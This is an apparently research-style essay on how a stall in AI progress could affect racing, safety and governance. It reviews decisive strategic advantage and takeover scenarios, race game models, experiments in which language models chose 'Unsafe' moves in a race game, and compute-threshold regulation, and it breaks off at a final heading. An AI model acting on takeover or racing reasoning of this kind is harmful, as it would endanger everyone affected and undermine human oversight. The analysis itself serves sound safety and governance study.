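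The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a related argument in *Superintelligence* (2014) about how an AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to take control of the world. If AI went from human level to far beyond it within days or weeks, a project a few months ahead would finish that transition before anyone else began it, and could then stop its rivals. Bostrom thought the leading project might gain such an advantage even in a slower transition, because progress would probably accelerate once AI was doing most of the work of improving itself.

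*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) used history to argue that a short lead could be decisive. Thirty years of ordinary technological progress has sometimes been enough of a lead for one state to dominate others. If AI made technology advance 10 times faster than usual, a 3-year lead would be worth that much, and at 100 times faster, a lead of about 4 months would be. The argument fails if secrets also leak ten or more times faster. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo later wrote that a key part of the original argument was flawed, and offered a revised version. The size of the lead needed is therefore uncertain, but faster progress makes a lead of any given length worth more, and unused computing power would make progress faster.

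### A new method that needs vast computing power

If the new method needed enormous training runs, the largest owners of chips and the customers who rent the most from them would get ahead. Publishing the method would help small followers very little at first, because they could not afford to use it. The largest owners and renters would also get ahead if an agreed halt ended and the leading developers went back to scaling the old methods.

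The jump would be much faster than in the past. Alexander notes that developers spent most of the five years between the invention of the transformer and ChatGPT scaling up. At the recent growth rate of fivefold a year, increasing training compute 1,000-fold takes 4.3 years. After a long stall, a company could switch chips from serving customers to training and make much of that increase in a single run lasting weeks or months. OpenAI used about half its compute for inference in 2025, so it would have many chips to switch.

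High running costs might limit the effect at first. If the new system needed 100 times more compute per task than the old one, its owner could at first run only 1% as many copies, and Ord suggests that policymakers might then have time to study it before it transformed anything. Five years of flat spending would weaken this protection, because an owner with 11 times more chips could run 11% as many copies instead of 1%, and more if running models had become cheaper in other ways.

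At the rates in the worked example, a developer with a thousandth of the leader's compute would wait 5.1 years before it could repeat the leader's first run. Strong followers would probably wait much less, since the best Chinese companies are only three to ten months behind today despite having far fewer chips. The leader could therefore plausibly keep a lead of several months over the strongest followers and several years over small ones.

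A leader that earned more from its better system could buy more chips and so extend its lead. A report by RAND, an American research organisation, models two competing economies and the gaps between them in technology, hardware and how widely they use AI. Each gap can widen the others, so a temporary lead in technology may become a lasting one.

### A cheap method that soon becomes known

If anyone could use a new method and others soon learned about it, its discoverer would have only a brief lead, like the four months OpenAI had with reasoning models. After a stall, many developers would already have a model at the old frontier and the skills to improve it, so they might copy a new method even faster.

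The field would then be as crowded as before, but at a higher level of capability. The largest owners could still run about 1,000 times as many copies of a model as a follower with a thousandth of their compute. They would also have better models if the method improved with more compute. But a single attack using the new capability would not require more copies or better models.

Unused computing power would make this jump fast for everyone, because no developer would have to build a data centre first and those without chips could rent them. If dozens of developers adopted a cheap method within weeks of each other, defenders would lose the months of warning that a leader's head start usually gives them today.

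### A cheap method that its discoverer keeps secret

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks an advance of this kind could happen very suddenly. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has discovered yet, and that the human brain is proof it can exist. He thinks AI built on this core would be far more powerful than language models and need far less compute. Once the new kind of AI did anything impressive, he thinks researchers might need only 0 to 30 more person-years to reach superintelligence (AI far better than humans at nearly everything). A team of 30 could do that work in a year or less.

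This could happen even if language models kept improving. In a June 2026 update to his post *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, Byrnes regrets using the word "plateau". He compares language models to chess programs, which improve with every version but will never take over the world. Language models might likewise keep getting better at some things while always lacking other abilities that matter more.

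There are good reasons to expect a slower change. The first version of a new method usually works worse than later ones, and developers could combine it with existing models to get some of the benefit early. The human brain evolved in small steps, each useful, which suggests that a partial version of its design would be useful too. An early version would be inefficient, so it would probably work first on a very large cluster, and only later on the few chips that a small group could afford. Byrnes replies that a partial version might do nothing that language models can't already do, so nobody would notice it until it was almost complete.

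DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero provides some evidence for both sides. Ord recounts that it began with no knowledge of the game, had surpassed the version that beat the world champion Lee Sedol after 36 hours of training, and reached its peak after 40 days. So a program can go from beginner to far above human level very quickly once the method is right. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and the program came from a leading company with plenty of compute.

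If Byrnes is right, the discoverer would lead for as long as it kept the discovery secret, or permanently if it used the lead to stop everyone else. The discoverer could be a small developer. Suppose it had a thousandth of a leader's chips, but its new system needed only a thousandth of the compute for the same work. It could do as much work as the leader, and could rent more chips before anyone knew why it wanted them. After a crash, those chips might be cheap and plentiful. A large company that made the same discovery could run the equivalent of billions of copies of today's systems on the chips it already had.

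Each of the largest companies is more likely than any smaller developer to discover a new method, because the largest companies have the most researchers and the most compute for experiments. But no developer has a majority of the world's compute, and OpenAI had only 10% to 15% of what was running at the end of 2025. The more widely a stall spread expertise and cheap chips, the more likely someone outside the leading companies would be to find the method first.

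## Are developers less careful when there are more of them and they are level?

If a new method appeared after a stall, every developer able to use it would have to choose how much time to spend on safety before going ahead. Nobody has observed a race to build a system that could cause a catastrophe, so the evidence comes from mathematical models and a few experiments with games. In most of the models, each developer is less careful when there are more of them. The results for evenly matched developers differ. In one well-known model they take no precautions at all, while in a newer one they can hold back together.

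### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ. It then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c − s* finishes first. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

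The range μ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If μ is 2, the skill gap between the best and worst possible teams matters twice as much as dropping every precaution.

A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team chooses the safety level that is best for it given the others' choices (a Nash equilibrium), and that level depends on what the teams know about each other.

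Suppose first that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that the best team leads the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake it only by choosing safety below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth at most *s* − Δ to the runner-up, and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the runner-up has no reason to undercut the leader as long as *s* is at most Δ/*e*. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, or complete safety if Δ/*e* is above 1.

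If the top two teams are exactly level (Δ = 0) and there is any enmity between them, either can win by being slightly less careful than the other. The winner therefore takes no precautions, and disaster is certain.

Teams behind the runner-up make no difference to the leader, since they would have to cut safety more than the runner-up to win. Extra teams raise the risk only by making a close runner-up more likely. The average gap between the top two teams is μ/(*n* + 1), where μ is the range of capability and *n* is the number of teams. With a range of 2, the gap averages 0.67 for two teams and 0.18 for ten.

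If teams know nobody's capability, including their own, the number of teams matters for another reason. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But the cut hurts the team only if it would have won anyway, and with *n* teams the chance of that is 1/*n*, so a team with more rivals has less to lose by being careless.

In the remaining case, each team knows only its own capability *x*. Strong teams can compete without taking the risks that weak teams take. The table gives the formulas for all three cases, where *k* = *e*(*n* − 1) + 1. Any safety level above 1 counts as 1, and any negative risk counts as zero.

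| What teams know | Safety of the winner | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | μ/(*en*) | 1 − μ/(*en*) |
| Only their own | *x*/*k* | 1 − *n*μ/((*n* + 1)*k*) if μ is below *k*; otherwise *k<sup>n</sup>*/((*n* + 1)μ*<sup>n</sup>*) |
| Everyone's | Δ/*e* | 1 − μ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) if μ is below *e*; otherwise add (μ − *e*)*<sup>n+1</sup>*/(*e*(*n* + 1)μ*<sup>n</sup>*) |

With enmity 1, range 2 and public capabilities, two teams face a risk of 1 − 2/3 + 1/12, or about 42%. The next table shows the same calculation for more teams, and for a milder race with enmity 0.5 and range 4.

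| Race | Teams | Nobody's capability known | Own known | Everyone's known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, range 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| | 10 | 80% | 82% | 82% |
| Enmity 0.5, range 4 | 2 | 0% | 4.7% | 12% |
| | 5 | 0% | 4.0% | 27% |
| | 10 | 20% | 34% | 44% |

In one cell of the table, having more teams lowers the risk. In the milder race with private information, the risk is 4.0% with five teams, compared with 4.7% with two. Only weak teams skimp on safety in that race, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are five teams.

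The exception is narrow because each extra rival also raises the capability threshold above which teams are fully safe. The threshold is 1.5 with two teams, 3 with five, and 5.5 with ten, which is more than any team can have. The risk is lowest with three or four teams, rises above the two-team level at six (6.4%) and reaches 34% at ten.

Armstrong and colleagues also stress that knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous. In these examples, the effect is largest when there are few teams. In the fiercer race, going from complete ignorance to complete knowledge raises the risk by 42 percentage points for two teams but only 2 for ten.

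### Applying the model to a stall

A stall seems to move every variable in the model in the direction that raises risk. It would add teams and narrow the differences between them, and everyone would see from public leaderboards how close the others were. If a stall turned two teams with a range of 2 into ten teams with a range of 0.5, the risk with enmity 1 and public capabilities would rise from 42% to 95%.

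Falling costs would lead fairly directly to more teams. The rest of this mapping rests on assumptions. The weakest is that developers with equally good AI systems would have equal capability in the race model, where capability means the ability to build the next system. A follower that had matched a stalled frontier with a thousandth of the leader's chips would still be far behind in that race, unless the new method needed little computing power.

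Public rankings also measure existing models, and after a long stall nobody would know who was best placed to find or use a new method. Armstrong and colleagues thought the AI research of 2013 was close to their no-information case because organisations knew their own resources but not how hard the problem was or which approach would work. A stall might bring that ignorance back. The no-information case is the safest of the three, but in the fiercer race its risk still rises from zero with two teams to 80% with ten. The added safety would also end when someone showed that a method worked.

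The model assumes that the race ends when one team wins and that only the winner can cause a disaster. Neither assumption suits a crowded field, where the second or tenth developer to adopt a method might cause the disaster instead. Counting these later chances would make a large number of developers look more dangerous. On the other hand, the teams choose their safety level once and cannot respond to each other, which rules out mutual restraint.

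### Two firms with profits to lose

AI companies earn money while they compete, and a catastrophe would end those earnings. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when the prospect of losing those earnings would alone make two firms slow down.

Each firm can develop at any speed from 0 to 1 and can change its speed at any time. A safety threshold, which represents the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. Disaster is possible only while the frontier is above this threshold. The hazard (the probability of disaster per unit of time) then rises or stays constant as the gap grows, and it continues during a pause until the threshold catches up.

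A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, and α is larger than β.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In the racing pattern, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing pattern, a firm that is behind races to catch up, while the leader may race for a time and then wait for the other firm. When the firms are level, they move together at the same speed as the threshold, or pause if they are somewhat above it.

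The outcome depends on the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold as profitable as it is under the true, changing hazard.

- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium of this kind has level firms pacing forever from the threshold.
- From there up to (1 − *g*)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

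These results are for strategies that depend only on the firms' current positions. When both firms speed up, each one's progress partly cancels the other's, so their profits grow faster by only (1 − *g*)(α − β). A firm that speeds up while its rival's plans stay the same gains (1 − *g*)α. If the cost of speeding up is between those two values, racing is bad for the pair, but a firm does better to race if its rival is going to.

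In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is 0.5, so the boundaries are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. Firms that start level on the threshold each get 0.40 from pacing forever and 0.345 from racing forever, in units of current profit, so both prefer pacing. But a firm with a small lead that slows down against a rival determined to race gets only 0.340, so it won't slow down alone, and whether the firms race depends on what each expects the other to do.

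Level firms can hold back together because neither has a lead to give up, whereas a leader that slows down loses the extra profit its lead brings. If one level firm speeds up, its rival notices at once and follows, so the first firm gains little and both face the danger. In the pacing pattern, the leader often waits on purpose until the follower draws level, and then the firms go on together. Armstrong and colleagues' level teams, by contrast, have no second move, so a team that cuts corners wins before anyone can respond.

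But even level firms race if the frontier is too far above the threshold, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up too much growth and staying in danger for too long. A stall could help by letting the threshold overtake the frontier. If capability stood still at the threshold for five years while safety advanced at half the maximum development speed, the firms could then race for another five years before they reached the threshold again. This assumes that safety research continues during the stall and that nobody can exceed the maximum speed. If a firm had large stocks of unused computing power, one training run might take it straight past the threshold.

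### Hidden progress

Firms in the basic model see each other's capabilities immediately. Real companies hold some models back, so Fudenberg and Koh add a delay *L* between developing an AI model and deploying it, and assume that rivals see nothing until deployment.

During the delay, a firm can race in secret while its rival keeps to the safe pace. By the time the rival finds out, the firm has a lead of *L*(1 − *g*), which the rival can't close if both then race. A longer delay makes this lead larger, which makes racing in secret more tempting.

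With the numbers above and a constant hazard of 0.9, pacing survives only if the delay is shorter than about 0.61 units of time. In that time, a racing firm would more than triple its profit if its rival stood still. Pacing can survive any delay if the effective hazard is 1 or more, because no lead is worth the danger, but it cannot survive even a short delay if the hazard is below 0.5.

This is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information is harmful, because the two papers are about different kinds of information. A team that knows a rival's capability can judge how few precautions it must drop to win, whereas a firm that knows what a rival is doing can answer restraint with restraint. A crowded field after a stall could easily have too much of the first kind and too little of the second, because public leaderboards would show that dozens of developers were level while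 outsiders would not know what any of them was training.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies a related game in which a firm that stops can never start again, and in which the danger comes only from advancing. If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, there is an equilibrium in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. Faster detection usually helps, but it can also make each firm wait for the other to stop first.

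Trust also matters in that game. Each firm thinks there is some chance that its rival will never stop, and if that chance is high enough, both race until disaster. The analysis covers two firms, but the problem would probably grow with the number of firms. If each rival independently had a 5% chance of being unwilling to stop, a firm with nine rivals would face a 37% chance that at least one would carry on.

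### More than two developers

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* proves nothing about more than two firms, so it cannot show that many evenly matched developers would restrain themselves. *Racing to Ruin* shows that two firms never advance past a certain limit if they see each other's decisions perfectly, and a footnote extends the argument to any number of firms. A firm that stops at the limit knows that the others will see it stop. Each remaining firm can reason the same way about the rest, until the last firm has no reason to continue alone.

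The hazard at which firms stop can itself rise as more firms join. In one of the paper's examples, customers favour the better product. A firm that is level with all its rivals has a share of 1/*n*, so the more rivals there are, the more business it can win from them by advancing. With one set of the paper's values, the proportional gain from advancing is 0.3 + (1 − 1/*n*), and firms stop when the hazard reaches that gain. Two firms would stop at a hazard of 0.8. With perfect observation, ten firms would still stop, but at a hazard of 1.2, which is 50% higher.

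*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. In the model, splitting the same total among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. This result bears closely on a spending stall, in which new developers might join while the industry's total budget stayed flat.

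*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which careful and careless behaviour spread as teams occasionally copy others that are doing better. Teams go through many rounds of development, earning a small benefit in each, and the first to finish wins a large prize. A team that ignores safety works *s* times as fast (1.5 times in the paper's examples) but has a probability *p* of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. A team can always be safe, always be unsafe, or be safe until a rival is unsafe.

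If the prize is large and near, the teams as a group do better with safety whenever *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*, which is 0.33 in the example. But imitation favours safety only when *p* is above

*1 − 1/(N × H<sub>N</sub> × s)*

where *N* is the number of teams and *H<sub>N</sub>* is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*N*. Between the two values, the teams would all gain from being careful and become careless anyway. With two teams this happens when the risk is between 33% and 78%. With five teams it happens up to 94%, and with ten up to 98%. One careless team is enough to win the race, and a larger group is more likely to contain one.

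These thresholds stay the same if a setback also destroys the careful teams' earnings. But they leave out harm to anyone outside the race, so the point at which safety is better for society is probably below 33%.

Han and colleagues find that careful teams do well over a much wider range of risks when the prize is very far away, because the benefits of each round then matter more than finishing first. For example, with two teams and a risk of 60%, careless behaviour takes over when the prize is near, but careful behaviour takes over when it is distant.

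A stall resembles the case where the prize is distant, because developers would expect no breakthrough soon and would make their money from existing products. They might therefore appear careful for years. A sudden discovery would bring the prize close, and developers could then gain from being careless, with more teams in the race than before. Good conduct during a stall would be weak evidence of how the same developers would behave after it.

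### Experiments with people

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) ran a similar game with online volunteers in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They analysed decisions by 338 people from 172 pairs. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player in front at the end won 100 points, or the two players split the points if they were level.

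A winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of this was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A player who finished behind faced no setback.

The payoffs give level players a reason to take risks even when both would do better by staying safe. In a nine-round race, two players who are always safe expect 59 points each. Two who are always unsafe expect 61 each if the maximum risk is 10%, but 27 if it is 60% and 7 if it is 90%. Yet if both have been safe throughout, a single Unsafe move breaks the tie and wins the whole prize for the player who makes it. That player expects about 99 points even when the maximum risk is 90%.

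Participants chose Unsafe often at every level of risk. They were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and those who disliked risk in a separate test were no more careful than the rest. These results did not support the two predictions the researchers had registered in advance.

The other findings come from analyses that the researchers chose after seeing these results. The best predictor of an Unsafe choice was the rival's last move. For a player who was level with their rival and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 80% higher if the rival had just chosen Unsafe.

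The evidence for the effect in the paper's title, falling behind, is weaker. When both players had just been safe, each step of lead lowered a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This estimate was barely statistically significant, and was not significant when the analysis left out each player's first move. For players who had just been unsafe while their rival was safe, a larger lead was associated with slightly more Unsafe choices.

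The experiment shows that people copy a rival's carelessness and that a large personal risk does not reliably stop them, but it provides little direct evidence about a crowded field. Every race had two players who started level, so Fernández Domingos and Han could not compare small groups with large ones or equal starts with unequal ones. A setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas a catastrophe would hurt everyone.

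### Experiments with language models

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) gave the same game to AI language models and added versions with three, four and five players. In the first five rounds of two-player races, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The seven models ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 33%.

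The larger races used two small OpenAI models in 180 races.

| Players | GPT-5-nano: Unsafe choices | GPT-5.4-nano: Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.2% | 83.7% |
| 4 | 26.8% | 87.0% |
| 5 | 21.9% | 84.0% |

Both models were most careless with four players, and neither became steadily more careless as the group grew. The comparison can't isolate the effect of group size, because adding a player also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions.

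Position in the race affected one of the models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead and 33% when it was last, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed near 85% in every position. The wording of the instructions had a much larger effect than either position or the number of developers. Among the models that Pham and colleagues tested for this, describing the company's executive as very willing to take risks instead of very unwilling raised the rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points.

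The models may not have understood the game well enough for their choices to count as strategy. In a separate check, Pham and colleagues tested a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next position correctly only 22% of the time and the expected payoff 17%. These experiments are useful for anyone planning to let AI agents make such decisions, but they are poor evidence about how companies or governments would behave.

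### When being level is dangerous

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the pressure to race into impatience, harm that falls on others, and the contest between rivals. On this breakdown, equality most obviously affects the contest, since a firm with a close rival has the most to gain or lose from a small change in speed.

How dangerous that is depends on the value of coming first. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers two powers that could each deploy AGI. The first to do so gains lasting dominance, and the other gets almost nothing. A catastrophe would hit both, whichever caused it. If a power expects its rival to deploy anyway, it can't escape the danger by waiting, so the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect its decision. Both then rush to deploy, even when the expected result is worse than if neither had.

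Tan's model and Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* both assume that a disaster would harm everyone, but they reach opposite conclusions about whether this deters anyone. They differ because a player who holds back can change what its rival does in Fudenberg and Koh's model but not in Tan's. Continuing profits also give the second-placed firm something to protect. A company selling similar products to its rivals' customers is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's model, while a government that believes the first superintelligence will decide a war is closer to Tan's.

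How careful level developers are also depends on how reliably a small advantage wins. In *Racing to the Precipice*, level teams abandon safety completely because the slightest edge is decisive. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) makes the result uncertain instead. In its model, one of two level countries can gain speed by lowering its safety level from 1 to 0.85 while the other waits. This raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82% if luck plays a small part (an uncertainty of 0.1), but only to 57% if luck plays a large part (an uncertainty of 0.5). The smaller gain may not be worth the danger, so self-interest can then favour a moratorium. After a stall, nobody would know which approach would work, so cutting corners might improve a developer's chances only a little at first, and much more once the right approach was clear.

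Equality is therefore most likely to make developers careful if they earn continuing profits, see each other's progress quickly and believe that a catastrophe would ruin them all. It is most dangerous if the winner takes nearly everything, a small lead decides the race and nobody can respond in time. None of the models shows that having many developers encourages restraint, except in the narrow case where information is private and enmity is moderate. A few level companies that let outsiders watch their training runs would come closest to meeting the conditions for restraint. Dozens of level developers would be further from meeting them, especially if some had no profits to protect and trained their AI systems in secret.

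## Can rules and agreements hold when many actors can build the same system?

An agreement or a law could make developers hold back when they would not do so on their own, but both get harder to sustain as more developers become able to build the same system. Each party has more to gain by breaking a large agreement than a small one, and if a single reckless release can cause the harm the rules are meant to prevent, every extra developer makes such a release more likely.

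### How many rivals can keep an agreement

Economists have a standard model of why cartels with few members tend to outlast cartels with many, and it applies equally well to an agreement to slow AI development. Suppose *n* equal rivals hold back and share a profit of 1 each round, so each earns 1/*n*. A rival that breaks the agreement takes the whole profit for one round. The others then stop holding back too, and competition reduces everyone's profit to zero.

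Let δ, the discount factor, be the value that a rival places today on a dollar of profit in the next round. Keeping the agreement forever is worth

*(1/n) × (1 + δ + δ<sup>2</sup> + …) = 1 / (n(1 − δ))*

and breaking it is worth 1. Cooperation therefore holds only if

*δ ≥ 1 − 1/n*

Two rivals must value the next round at 0.5 or more, five at 0.8 and twenty at 0.95.

A round lasts as long as the others take to notice a breach and respond, so faster detection makes a large agreement easier to keep. If profit a year away is worth 10% less than profit today, two rivals can keep an agreement even if noticing and responding to a breach takes up to 6.6 years. The limit falls to 2.1 years for five rivals, about six months for twenty and five weeks for a hundred.

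The rivals must also expect to keep competing. Suppose twenty firms value the next round at 0.97 of the current one, which is enough to sustain an agreement. If they then see a 5% chance each round that a breakthrough will end the contest, the effective value falls to 0.92 and their agreement fails, although five firms could still keep one. An agreement that lasted through a stall could therefore collapse as soon as a new method seemed close.

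Real developers are unequal. A firm with a share *s* of the profit complies only if its δ is at least 1 − *s*, so the smallest firm has the least reason to comply. But this assumes that any cheater can take the whole market, and a developer with a thousandth of the leader's chips could not serve the leader's customers. If cheating would only double that developer's profit for a round, it would comply with a δ of 0.5, however many rivals it had. The model is therefore too pessimistic about whether small companies that sell ordinary AI products would comply, but too optimistic about a developer that could use a breach to gain a lasting lead, because retaliation would do little harm to that developer.

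### The chance that someone is reckless

A rule against dangerous releases can fail even if nearly everyone obeys it. If each of *n* actors independently has a probability *p* of releasing a dangerous system, the chance that none of them does is (1 − *p*)*<sup>n</sup>*, so the chance of at least one release is

*1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>*

With *p* at 1%, the total risk is about 5% for five actors, 39% for fifty and 99% for five hundred. Adding years has the same effect as adding actors, so if the 1% applies to each year, five actors reach 39% after ten years. To keep the total at 5%, each of fifty actors would have to cut its own risk to 0.1%, and each of five hundred to 0.01%.

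The actors need not be malicious or even careless. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a problem they called the unilateralist's curse. It arises when several well-meaning people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each must judge whether it would do more good than harm. If they all act on their own judgement, the most optimistic of them decides for the rest.

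Suppose a release would do harm, and each actor's estimate of its value has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation as large as that harm. Each actor then has a 16% chance of wrongly concluding that the release is a good idea. If any of five actors can go ahead alone, the chance that at least one does is 58%. If a majority of the five has to approve, the chance of release is 3%. Adding more actors would raise the first probability and lower the second. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg therefore recommended that people in this position defer to the group, but a developer that has already downloaded the weights it needs has no obligation to ask anyone.

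The 39% figure assumes that developers err independently, which is its weakest assumption. Developers often use similar methods, build on the same open-weight models and rely on the same safety tests, so they will tend to be wrong together. Suppose the usual tests miss a danger in one case out of ten. When they miss it, each developer has a 10% chance of releasing the system, and when they catch it, nobody releases it. Each developer's overall risk is still 1%, but the chance of at least one release is about 10% with fifty developers and stays there with five hundred.

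The total risk is slightly higher if some developers are less careful than others. If 49 developers each had a risk of 0.5% and one had a risk of 25.5%, the average would still be 1%, but the total would be 42%. Competition would raise the total more if each developer became less careful as rivals multiplied, as most of the race models predict.

### How compute thresholds lose their grip

Existing laws mostly use training compute to determine which AI developers governments supervise. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) explains why this measure is attractive. Huge training runs are expensive, so few developers carry them out. They also need large clusters of chips that are hard to hide, and the size of a run gives officials some idea of what a model will be able to do before its release.

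Two such thresholds apply today. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Since August 2025, the developer of such a model has had to assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Its strictest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so many followers would be exempt from them whatever they trained. The US federal government also had a reporting threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but President Trump revoked the order behind it on the first day of his second term.

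A fixed compute threshold covers a smaller share of capable systems as algorithms improve. If algorithms become 2.8 times as efficient each year, the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold about every 2.2 years (ln(10)/ln(2.8)). The table follows a capability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train when a stall begins. The last column shows how many H100 chips could do the training in 90 days at half their peak speed.

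| Years into the stall | Operations needed | H100s for a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10<sup>26</sup> | 26,000 |
| 2.2 | 10<sup>25</sup> | 2,600 |
| 4.5 | 10<sup>24</sup> | 260 |
| 6.7 | 10<sup>23</sup> | 26 |
| 8.9 | 10<sup>22</sup> | 3 |

After one year, a follower could match the stopped frontier with 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, well below California's threshold. After a little over two years, the compute needed would fall below the European threshold as well. If algorithms improved only 9% a year, each tenfold drop would take 27 years, so it would take much longer for a follower to get below the thresholds. The last rows of the table are theoretical, because a large model would not fit in the memory of three chips.

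Cheaper hardware would bring more companies above the regulatory threshold. Regulators would have more companies to supervise, while equally capable models appeared below the threshold.

As a fallback, European law also lets the European Commission designate a model based on its capabilities. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) argues that this has probably depended on officials already knowing the few leading companies. Whenever OpenAI releases a model, for example, the Commission can decide that the law covers it. If dozens of little-known developers reached the same level, the EU's AI Office, with its limited staff, would have to work out which of their models to test. Caputo also notes that a limit on training compute can miss improvements that come from letting a finished model reason for longer.

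### Lower thresholds and chip inspections

Regulators could lower the threshold as algorithms improve. Kembery observes that supporters of compute limits expect this, but that the evidence and procedures for doing it remain unclear. Estimates of algorithmic progress differ too much to settle how fast the threshold should fall. Each cut would also bring more harmless models under the rules.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, written at MIRI) proposes a draft treaty with much lower starting limits. The treaty would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require officials to approve and monitor runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. The ban would have covered DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because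 nobody knows how large a run would have to be to produce a dangerous system.

To enforce the limits, governments would have to find the world's existing AI chips, using sales records, mandatory reports, power consumption, whistleblowers and spies. Voluntary registration would not be enough, since each government would suspect the other of hiding chips. They would track new chips from the factory. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. Inspectors would at first need physical access to the chips to tell whether their owners were running existing models or training new ones.

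The 16-chip limit suits the thresholds well at first. At half their peak speed, 16 H100s would take about two weeks to perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations and four years to perform 10<sup>24</sup>. But Scher and colleagues assume that algorithms improve threefold a year. After four years at that rate, a capability that had needed 10<sup>24</sup> operations would need 1/81 as many, which the same 16 chips could perform in 18 days.

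### Restricting research, data and use

For this reason the draft treaty also restricts research on better AI algorithms. If efficiency kept tripling every year, ordinary home computers would eventually be able to train dangerous systems, and Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could or should monitor them. They worry more about sudden advances, which might come without warning. By one estimate, the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A method outside deep learning might need so little compute that chip inspectors would never notice it.

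A research ban that worked would keep chip monitoring useful for much longer. If algorithmic efficiency grows 2.8-fold a year, a 90-day run that needs 26,000 H100s at the start would need only 16 after about seven years. If a ban slowed that growth to 9% a year, the same drop would take 86 years.

Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can contribute to the research such a ban would cover, few enough for governments to check on them through interviews, whistleblower programmes and intelligence work. Inspectors would also look for unapproved methods in the medium-sized training runs that the treaty allows. A long stall would make enforcement harder, because more organisations would employ people with the relevant skills, and governments can't trace ideas through sales records. The method that ended the stall might also come from someone no agency had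 thought to watch.

Kembery suggests paying more attention to data as well as algorithms. For example, a government could keep detailed results from dangerous virus experiments out of public collections, so that a model trained on public text would not learn them. This could work for a few narrow dangers if the data were not already public. It would do little about hacking, because a model learns to hack largely from the same code that teaches it to program well.

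Rules on use apply after someone has trained a model. Companies that rent out chips could check their customers' identities and refuse to run certain kinds of work. Such rules can limit large operations even if the weights are public, because running many copies takes specialised chips, most of which are in data centres. They are less effective against someone who needs only a few successful runs. Scher and colleagues would prefer to stop development before dangerous systems exist, because afterwards governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them, which is more intrusive. It would be too late to do this for capabilities that models already have when a stall begins.

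### How many countries would have to join

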